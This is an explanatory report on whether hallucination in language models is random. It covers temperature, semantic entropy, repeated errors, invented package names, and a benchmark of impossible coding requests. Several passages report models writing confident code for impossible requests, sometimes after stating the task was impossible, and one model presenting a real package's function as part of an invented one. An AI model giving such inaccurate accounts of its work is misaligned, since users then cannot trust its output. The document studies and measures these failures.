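# Is hallucination in language models random, and what controls it?

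## What hallucination is and what it would mean for it to be random

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. All of them sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce text that reads fluently but is false or is not supported by the material they were given. Hallucination can look random to a user, because a model may answer ten questions correctly and then make up the eleventh answer in the same confident tone. Whether it is random depends first on how the model produces text.

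### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The name DEEPSEEK may be split into the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The prompt is the user's request plus any documents or earlier conversation. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture at MIT, describes a basic chatbot as this one step repeated.

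Suppose the prompt ends "The capital of Australia is", and a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80, "Sydney" 0.15 and everything else 0.05 (the numbers are invented). Software that always picks the most probable token will print "Canberra" every time, while software that draws in proportion to the probabilities will print "Sydney" about 15 times in 100. The temperature setting controls this choice. At 0 the most probable token always wins, and higher values make the others more likely. If the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" were swapped, the model would print "Sydney" every time at temperature 0, and the error would be perfectly regular. Chance enters when the software picks a token, but the probabilities come from training and the prompt.

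A model's context window is the largest number of tokens its developer says it can accept at once. The context length is the number of tokens it receives in a given request. If someone pastes a short contract into a model with a one-million-token window and asks a question about it, the context length might be 5,000 tokens. The context length grows as the conversation continues.

A very small context window can cause errors by itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". On an even mix of "she" and "he" sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time. When all the relevant text fits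 inside the window, a small window can't explain why errors rise with context length, so the rise must have another cause.

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. (Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model; a closed model is available only through its developer's service.) As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, no statement in this text is labeled "true" or "false".

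*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the pretrained model as a completion machine that continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Fine-tuning then trains the model on chosen example answers, typically instructions paired with good responses. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training adjusts it towards those that receive a higher reward. In the common version, people rank competing answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers often use these later stages to reduce hallucination, though rewarding guesses can increase it.

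### Two kinds of hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, it came to cover false statements about the world.

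Liu and colleagues illustrate the document kind with a made-up news item in which a company, TechCorp, has quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the revenue correctly but says TechCorp exceeded expectations, and adds that the chief executive praised the company's strong performance. A reader can find these errors using only the article.

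Kalai and colleagues got false claims about the world when they asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning"; DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, and DeepSeek wrongly said the degree was from Harvard. None of the three gave the right title or year. These answers are also fabrications, which are hallucinations that invent something nonexistent, such as a paper, a software package or a person's record.

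An answer can be one kind of hallucination without being the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when the supplied text states that Google was founded in 2001. The answer is true, but it is still a hallucination if the task was to report what the text said. Liu and colleagues conclude that calling an output a hallucination requires first specifying what counts as the truth for the task, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. This seems right, and it matters for comparing studies, because a change that makes a model more faithful to its documents may not make its answers about the world more accurate.

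The technical labels are of limited help because papers define "extrinsic" differently. Many papers call a contradiction of the supplied text "intrinsic" and the other kind "extrinsic". Huang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for claims that nobody can verify from the source, whereas Kalai and colleagues use it for claims that contradict the training data or external reality.

Researchers also disagree about whether bluffing, or answering confidently despite uncertainty, counts as hallucination. Liu and colleagues want to use the word only when the model's internal picture of the world is wrong, and they classify bluffing as a separate fault that comes from incentives. Kalai and colleagues treat bluffing as the central case of hallucination. In practice, the broader usage is hard to avoid. Liu and colleagues' own formal definition counts any output with at least one false claim, regardless of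 what the model represents internally, so it includes a bluff that contains a false claim. Most tests are also based only on the output.

### Four questions inside the word "random"

Someone who calls hallucination random may mean that the same prompt does not give the same false answer again, that one cannot predict from the prompt and the model where errors will occur, that changing a setting does not change the rate, or that the rate cannot be zero. If one of these claims is true, the others may still be false.

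When a language model is asked the same question several times, its wrong answers sometimes vary and sometimes repeat. Kalai and colleagues give an example of each, both from DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. They asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. They also asked it how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. There is one, but in ten independent trials the model returned only "2" or "3". Some researchers call the birthday pattern confabulation, meaning that the false answers are arbitrary and differ from one attempt to the next. A well-known detection method looks for this kind of disagreement, so it can detect only some hallucinations. Sebastian Farquhar, one of its inventors, told Communications of the ACM, for *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, that it does not work when a model is consistently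 wrong.

It can be possible to predict where a model will make an error without predicting what the error will be. A model that doesn't know a person's birthday and guesses a date has, as OpenAI notes, a 1-in-365 chance of being right. The guess is almost certainly wrong, even though we can't predict which date the model will give. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, but are likely to make errors on a birthday that appears only once in the training data, in an obituary. The wording of a question can also help predict errors. In tests for *HalluScore* (2026), a set of questions designed to measure hallucination, questions built on a false premise led every model to hallucinate.

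A single response can be unpredictable even though the hallucination rate over a thousand responses follows from the choice of model, the prompt or the training. Similarly, each throw of a loaded die is uncertain, but the loading sets the long-run share of sixes. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names each, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. Across all the models, 33.6% of responses still assigned the nonexistent species to a category. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 92% for the small open-weight model llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Since every model received the same names and prompt, a spread this large is very unlikely to be noise.

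A procedure around the model can also shift the average. Horokh and Rizzo describe an experiment in which a model answers each question twice, and the system prints "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. Declining to answer in this way is called abstention. It reduced both hallucinations and correct answers for the four models in the experiment. The procedure doesn't catch a false answer that the model gives both times.

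Sources appear to disagree about whether the hallucination rate can be zero. OpenAI states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Much of the disagreement comes from how hallucination is defined. In the proof, each input has one correct output and any other output counts as a hallucination, usually including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods, so by their definition a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates.

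Kalai and colleagues do accept that hallucination is inevitable in one case, that of a model fresh from pretraining that is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A hallucination rate of zero is therefore possible on the definition most people have in mind, but the models that reach it, such as one that answers "I don't know" to every question, are of little use. For a model that people would want to use, the practical question is how many correct answers it loses for a given reduction in hallucination.

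### What a hallucination rate is a share of

A model can give fewer false answers by abstaining, so a hallucination rate means little without its denominator. For example, a model might answer 450 of 1,000 test questions correctly, answer 110 incorrectly, and abstain on 440. The wrong answers are 11% of all questions, about 20% of the questions it attempted (110 of 560), and 20% of the questions it did not answer correctly (110 of 550).

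All three denominators are in use. *HalluScore* divides by all responses. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides by all responses except abstentions in its measure of how broad a model's knowledge is. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, divides by the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially.

Two of the results in the worked example happen to be nearly equal. OpenAI's figures for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much they can differ. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The table applies each denominator to these figures.

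| Wrong answers as a share of | Worked example | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 11% | 26% | 75% |
| Attempted questions | 20% | 54% | 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 20% | 33% | 99% |

The newer model does better on every row, but the size of its advantage varies widely. The gap is 22 percentage points among attempted questions, which show how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of these. Among questions not answered correctly, which show how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer, the gap is 66 points.

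That last denominator shrinks as a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose a second model answers 850 of the 1,000 questions correctly, answers 110 incorrectly and abstains on 40. It is wrong on 11% of all questions, like the first model, but its rate among questions not answered correctly is 110 of 150, or 73%.

Even careful readers can mistake what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives an older Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, and defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. Correct and incorrect answers can't add up to 142% of the total, so the two figures must have different denominators. Under the test's own formula, the 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model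 did not answer correctly, which means it gave incorrect answers to about 40% of all questions.

On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%). Neither measure alone gives the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly.

The hallucination rate also depends on what is counted. Liu and colleagues break the TechCorp summary into three claims and find two of them false, so the rate is two in three if we count claims and one in one if we count responses. Questions about invented species names have no right answers, so the rate is the share of responses in which the model failed to abstain.

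## Asking the same question repeatedly: what changes and what stays the same

The most direct way to test whether hallucination is random is to give a model the same prompt many times and compare the answers. If the false answers differ each time, chance plays a large part in them. If the same false answer keeps appearing, something in the model or the prompt is producing it. The results also depend on the temperature setting, which controls how much chance is involved.

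### What temperature does to an error

A model first computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software then converts the scores into probabilities. If s is a token's score and T is the temperature, the formula is:

probability of the token = exp(s/T) ÷ (sum of exp(s/T) over all tokens)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, and a high one shrinks them. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, because it would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

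Suppose only two answers are possible, each is a single token, and their scores differ by 1. At temperature T = 1, the higher-scoring answer is exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely as the other, so the software picks it 73% of the time. At T = 0.5, the ratio is exp(2), or about 7.4, and the share rises to 88%. The error rate therefore falls if the higher-scoring answer is correct and rises if it is wrong.

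| Temperature | Error rate if the wrong answer scores higher | Error rate if the right answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature toward 0 removes the error if the right answer scores higher, and makes the error certain if the wrong answer scores higher. On a set of questions split evenly between these two cases, the hallucination rate would be 50% at every temperature. At T = 1, many of the errors would appear in some runs and not in others, while near T = 0, half the questions would always get a wrong answer and the other half never would.

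Temperature also affects how consistent an error looks in a repeat test. If there are two possible answers and the wrong one's logit is higher by 1, the chance that ten attempts all give the wrong answer is about 4% at T = 1 and 28% at T = 0.5. Researchers run repeat tests at different temperatures, so their counts of consistent errors aren't directly comparable.

### Wrong answers that change

The best case for randomness comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). It studies confabulations, which are false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D, although the instructions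 are identical. The paper distinguishes confabulations from errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

Comparing only the wording of repeated answers would raise too many alarms, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar's detection method, called semantic entropy, measures disagreement between meanings instead, in three steps:

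1. The model answers the same question several times. The main experiments used ten answers at temperature 1.
2. A second program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other. In the main experiments, the model GPT-3.5 made this judgment.
3. The program computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group and ln is the natural logarithm. The entropy is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more meanings.

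In the full version, p comes from the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of the answers that fall into the group. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two. The groups contribute −0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.35, −0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.36 and −0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.32, for a total of about 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. A system can decline to answer whenever the entropy is above some cutoff.

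Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open-weight models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school mathematics. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wording.

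Some of the program's mistakes were false alarms. When asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both answers were right, but the program treated them as different meanings and flagged a confabulation.

The method can also work on longer text. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

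Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are a principal category of error. They argue this because semantic entropy, which can only detect unstable answers, did better than a trained classifier that could in principle learn to spot other errors too. This evidence is indirect, and the set-up favoured unstable answers. The researchers withheld the reference passages that come with some of the questions, partly to induce confabulations, because the models were too accurate with the passages. Still, it seems safe to say that many of the wrong answers in these tests were unstable.

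Semantic entropy is 0 when a model gives the same answer ten times, whether that answer is right or wrong. Its usefulness for detecting hallucinations therefore depends on how often models repeat the same wrong answer.

### Wrong answers that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at these errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collected wrong answers that models gave at temperature 0, then drew 15 more answers to each question at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors, depending on the model and the questions. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

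This result follows partly from the definition, since errors selected for agreement will score low on a measure of disagreement. The decline in other kinds of detector is more informative. Classifiers trained on the model's internal state, which do not compare answers, fell from a range of 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. Self-consistent errors appear to look more like correct answers than other errors do, even inside the model.

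Tan and colleagues also compared open-weight models from 2024, ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If the pattern holds for newer models, a larger share of errors will be repeatable as models grow, and asking again will expose fewer of them.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, give a rough idea of how often models repeat a wrong answer. They asked factual questions three times each, changing only the random seed, and looked at questions on which all three answers were wrong. They called the error a "Ghost" if at least two of the answers agreed and "Flickering" if all three differed. In one Ghost error, a model said three times that the athlete Masahito Noto's sport was baseball, when it was football. In one Flickering error, a model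 was asked who composed "The Mission" and answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, when the correct answer was Ennio Morricone.

Ghosts made up 59–77% of the errors for Qwen2.5 7B and 62–67% for Llama 3.1 8B, across three sets of questions. These figures probably overstate how often errors repeat, because only two of the three answers have to match, and on a question with only two plausible answers, at least two must. The study also leaves out any question that a model got right even once in three attempts, so it excludes errors like the sotorasib one.

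The same study shows that whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Two of its models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which fill in a masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Of the 347 questions that both models got wrong, 181 produced a Ghost error in LLaDA and a Flickering error in Dream, while only 17 showed the reverse. Part of this difference could come from how much randomness each model's software adds, since neither has an ordinary temperature setting that the researchers could match.

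### The package-name repeat test

The strongest evidence that models repeat the same hallucinations comes from computer code. Programmers install packages (bundles of reusable code) by name from public registries such as Python's PyPI. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and put malicious code under it, but the attack only works if models keep recommending that name to other people.

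In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested whether models repeat the package names they invent. They took 500 prompts that had already led a model to invent a package, ran each prompt ten more times, and counted how often the original name came back. It came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% in which it came back all ten times, and never came back in 39%. By subtraction, about 15% of the names came back two to nine times and about 3% exactly once.

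Across the ten repeat runs, 82% of the invented names returned either every time or never. This couldn't happen if every name had the same chance of returning. If that chance were 50% on each run, for example, only about one name in a thousand would return all ten times, about one in a thousand would never return, and most would return four, five or six times. This suggests that some invented names are close to being the model's fixed answer to a prompt, while others were unlikely picks that happened to come up in the original run.

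The test behind the 39% figure tracked only the original name, so a model that did not repeat it may have invented a different one. The figure is therefore not the share of hallucinations that a user could get rid of by asking again. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and two small open-weight models, are also old.

If many invented names are a model's most probable answer, lowering the temperature should help only up to a point, as Spracklen and colleagues found. For OpenAI's models, the share of recommended packages that did not exist rose only slightly between temperatures 0 and 1, then sharply between 1 and 2, where it reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers discarded improbable tokens before sampling, the rate rose slightly.

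*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also suggests that most package hallucination remains when randomness in sampling is removed. With ordinary sampling, models invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. When the software always picked the most probable token, the average was 19.3%. The comparison is not exact because the two averages are based on different numbers of outputs.

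The same invented name can also come from different models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the original study's prompts to five more recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Together they invented 2,282 distinct names, and all five invented the same 104. Those 104 are less than 5% of the distinct names, but they account for 42% of the times that a model referred to an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). Each model answered each prompt only once, so the experiment does not show how often a model repeats itself.

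Models that picked names at random would almost never agree this often. Churilov suggests two explanations. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, which then ends up in every model developer's training data. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. For example, @ember/service is a legitimate name inside code that uses the Ember framework, but nobody can install it as a separate package.

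Models share errors less often on ordinary factual questions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model can therefore catch some errors that repeated sampling misses. Their detector also used another model's internal state as that model processed the answer, which raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. For the 104 shared package names, asking any of the other four models might not have helped.

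### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A repeated error doesn't always mean that the model has learned something false. Spracklen and colleagues showed models a mixture of real package names and names the same models had invented, and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four models were right more than 75% of the time, while the fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. A model can therefore recommend a nonexistent package and, when asked separately, correctly classify it as invalid.

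Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied this more systematically. They first selected questions that a model answered correctly once at temperature 0 and all five times at temperature 0.5, which they treated as evidence that the model knew the answer. They then put the same questions into different prompts and looked for wrong answers at temperature 0. One prompt was a child's request for help with a big school project. Another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test in which guessing was better than leaving a blank.

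The new prompts turned some right answers into wrong ones, and the models gave some of these wrong answers with high certainty. The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy and the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they found the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had a certainty above that cutoff. For Mistral-7B, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a first-token probability above 0.5. For a version of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions, about a fifth had a first-token probability above 0.9.

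The two prompts produced these confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the errors are not just noise. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of questions in both sets of errors divided by the number in either. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen sets of wrong answers of the same size. The other models also showed more overlap than chance would produce.

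In the Alice and Bob prompt, Alice is the smarter student and Bob, who gives the answers, only needs to pass, so a model that plays Bob convincingly might be expected to get some questions wrong. The child's request contains no such hint but produced the same kind of error, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as role-play. However, the models had at most 27 billion parameters, and most were much smaller.

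Systems that abstain when a model is uncertain missed many of these errors, and the method that relied on variation between repeated answers did worst. But the model had answered the same questions correctly under the original prompt, so rewording the question could reveal a disagreement that repeating one prompt would not. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing as a possible extension of their method.

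### Why answers can vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the software makes no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Commercial services often return different text anyway. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces most of the variation to rounding.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. One user's token scores therefore shift slightly with the number of other people using the service.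 The server would give the same output every time if it received the same set of requests, but users can't see each other's requests, so the variation looks random to them.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The company then rewrote the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 responses came out the same. The rewritten software was slower. In a separate speed test, its best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

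Such small rounding differences can change the chosen token only when the two highest scores are almost tied, but once one token changes, the rest of the text can change too. In the Feynman example, both versions of the birthplace are true. If a true and a false answer were almost tied, rounding differences could make a hallucination appear in some runs and not in others, even at temperature 0. They could not correct an error when the wrong answer has a clear lead, such as the gap of 1 in the worked example. Fixing the order of addition makes a model's errors reproducible without making the model more accurate.

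## Impossible programming requests that fool nearly every model

Repeating a prompt shows how stable one model's errors are, while giving the same prompts to many models shows how much the errors depend on the prompt. Some prompts should fool almost every model and others almost none if the prompt largely decides the outcome. If hallucination were random, each model would instead fail on a different set of prompts.

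Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, made this comparison with 270 programming requests that nobody can satisfy, across six programming languages and 24 subcategories. They added 91 similar requests that do have a solution. Each of 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered every request once, for a total of 6,137 responses.

### The requests and the judge

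Some of the requests contradict mathematics or logic. One is for a data structure that stores an unlimited number of distinct keys in 1 MB of memory without any two colliding, which no future progress could make possible. Others name a package, a compiler setting or a network protocol that doesn't exist but could. If someone published a package under the invented name, the request would become valid. The division isn't exact, because the study's list of provable impossibilities includes an algorithm that only an unproven conjecture rules out.

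The right response to any of the 270 requests is to say what is wrong with it. Dasu and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it goes along with the request and produces code that has no basis in reality, even if the code runs. An ordinary bug in the answer to a solvable request doesn't count. The 91 solvable requests expose any model that does well only because it refuses everything. An earlier version of the study tested twelve models, and none refused a solvable request. In the current version, some reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) failed to return an answer to solvable requests.

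An automatic judge, which combined a fixed-rule program with a language model, labelled the study's 6,137 responses. The researchers checked the judge against only 138 human labels, so a difference of a few percentage points between two kinds of request shouldn't carry much weight. The judge probably makes fewer errors on invented packages, because a registry lists which names exist.

### One request: dotenv-vault-lite

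One request involves dotenv-vault-lite, a package that doesn't exist on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The name is easy to believe because JavaScript programmers use a real package, dotenv, to load passwords and other settings from a file. There is also a real dotenv-vault, and "lite" is a common ending for slimmed-down versions. A model could say that the package doesn't exist and suggest dotenv, but 16 of the 17 models went along with the request.

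A similar request was for code that converts data to JSON, a common text format, using an invented Rust package called serde_ultra. DeepCoder 14B explained how to add serde_ultra to a project, with a placeholder for the version number. It then used a function from serde_json, a real package, and described the function as part of serde_ultra.

Across all 270 requests, the models hallucinated on 54% and correctly refused 31%. On the remaining 15% they did neither, for example by using the real package that a misspelled name resembles. Hallucination rates for individual models ranged from 23% to 90%.

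About two-thirds of the hallucinations were confident code without any caveat. In the earlier version of the study, the model solved a different task without saying so in 12% of them, and in another 20% it warned that the task might be impossible or the package might not exist but wrote the code anyway. Qwen3-Coder 30B, for instance, noted that the 1 MB data structure was mathematically impossible and then wrote an implementation, so a lack of knowledge can't explain that error.

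### Could chance produce this much agreement?

Of the 270 requests, 33 fooled at least 16 of the 17 models and 10 fooled none. Suppose that every response were an independent draw with a 54% chance of hallucination. The chance that a given request fools at least 16 models would be:

17 × 0.54¹⁶ × 0.46 + 0.54¹⁷ ≈ 0.00044

The first term covers exactly 16 models and the second covers all 17. Multiplying by 270 gives an expected total of about 0.1 requests.

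| | Expected from independent draws at 54% | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that fool at least 16 models | 0.1 | 33 |
| Requests that fool no model | 0.0005 | 10 |
| Variance explained by prompt identity | 6% | 34% |
| Variance explained by model identity | under 1% | 15% |

The last two rows give the share of the variance in hallucination explained by which request a model received and by which model answered. Each hallucination scores 1 and every other response scores 0. The variance explained by prompt identity is the variance of the requests' average scores over the 17 models, divided by the variance of all the individual scores. The observed 34% is far above the 6% or so that chance alone would produce, since the average of 17 independent draws has 1/17 of the variance of a single draw.

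A single rate of 54% is unrealistic because some models hallucinate much more than others. But giving each model its own rate makes the observed agreement even less likely, and lowers the expected number of requests that fool at least 16 models to about 0.05. So the requests themselves must differ in how likely they are to fool a model.

This calculation shows that some requests carry more risk than others, but chance could still affect the individual responses. Requests for invented npm packages produced hallucinations 94% of the time. If each model independently had a 94% chance of hallucinating, a request would have a 73% chance of fooling at least 16 of the 17 models, so about nine of the 12 requests of this kind would do so. Near-unanimous failure is therefore unsurprising for this kind of request.

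The 34% and 15% shares also depend on which prompts and models were tested. The benchmark mixes many kinds of request, which raises the share for prompts, and a group of more similar models would have lowered the share for models. Because every model answered every request, the two shares don't overlap and add up to 49% of the variance. The rest comes from how particular models handle particular requests, plus any chance variation, and one response per prompt from each model is not enough to separate the two.

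The 17 models also aren't independent of one another, since several belong to the Qwen family and all of them probably learned from much of the same public text. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a system that passes a request from Llama 3.1 8B to the larger Llama 3.3 70B if the smaller model keeps recommending suspicious packages. The larger model also failed on 71 of the 85 requests it received. Raj and Sahu attribute this to the shared family and recommend a second model from another developer, but they didn't test one. The results of Dasu and colleagues suggest that switching developers may help less than Raj and Sahu hope, because models from different families fail on the hardest requests too.

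### What makes an invented name convincing

A correctly spelled but invented npm package name, such as dotenv-vault-lite, fooled the models 94% of the time, while a misspelled version of a real name fooled them 14% of the time. Neither package exists, so both requests are impossible to satisfy. But a misspelling resembles a well-known package closely enough for a model to spot the mistake, whereas the invented name contains no visible mistake.

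A model that corrects a user's misspelled package name may still invent a name that is nearly identical to a real one. In Churilov's test, where the questions contained no planted package name, 54 of the 104 names that all five models invented were one character away from a registered package.

The hallucination rate also depends on the programming language. In the earlier version of their study, Dasu and colleagues found a rate of 66% for invented Python modules and 40% for invented Java interfaces, both well below the rate for npm packages. They suggest that models are more reliable in the languages best represented in their training data, but this can't fully explain the difference, since JavaScript is also very common. On ordinary questions, all five of Churilov's models invented a larger share of Python packages than of JavaScript packages (5.1% against 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6), which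 reverses the order of the two languages. A model's tendency to accept invented names therefore seems to be separate from its tendency to invent them.

Dasu and colleagues took 522 responses in which a model went along with a mathematically impossible request and checked the imported packages against the public registries. Only three responses imported a package that didn't exist. The models made false claims about what their code could do, but they rarely invented a package when the request did not name one.

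### Routine work and questions

Each request appeared in one of ten wordings, assigned more or less at random. The models hallucinated on 64% of requests presented as examples for internal documentation, compared with 43% of those presented as coming from someone learning the language.

Pressure doesn't seem to explain the differences. In the earlier version of the study, requests that mentioned a deadline or a technical lead's instruction fell in the middle, with hallucination rates of 59% and 61%. Requests that presented the task as part of modernizing a service produced almost as many hallucinations as those for internal documentation. Dasu and colleagues argue that routine wording implies someone has already approved the task, while a question invites the model to check whether the task makes sense.

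This reading is reasonable, but the number of responses makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Each request appeared in only one wording. In the earlier version, 23 requests used the documentation wording and 32 used the learner's wording, so one group could have contained more convincing fabrications than the other. The ranking of the wordings stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for the mix of subcategories, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the documentation wording and two question wordings ran from 4 to 31 percentage points. Wording probably has an effect, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers plan a better test that would give every model every request in all ten wordings.

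### What model size helps with

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible algorithms and conflicting requirements. They were only slightly better at recognising invented packages.

| Kind of request | Hallucination rate, models up to 7 billion parameters | Hallucination rate, models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible algorithms and conflicting requirements | 84% | 32% |
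| Invented dependencies and features | 88% | 61% |
| Invented npm and Rust packages only | 100% | 85% |

The largest model of all, with 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on all 22 requests for invented npm and Rust packages.

One likely reason is that a model can learn about famous impossibilities from its training data, such as textbook explanations of why no program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop. A model can also infer that two requirements conflict. But no text states that dotenv-vault-lite doesn't exist. To refuse the request, a model would have to detect that the name was absent from its training data, then infer that the package is more likely to be fictional than new or obscure.

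In the earlier version of the study, 4% of the hallucinations from the two oldest models included a caveat, compared with 43% for the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Dasu and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn to detect a suspect request before they learn to refuse it.

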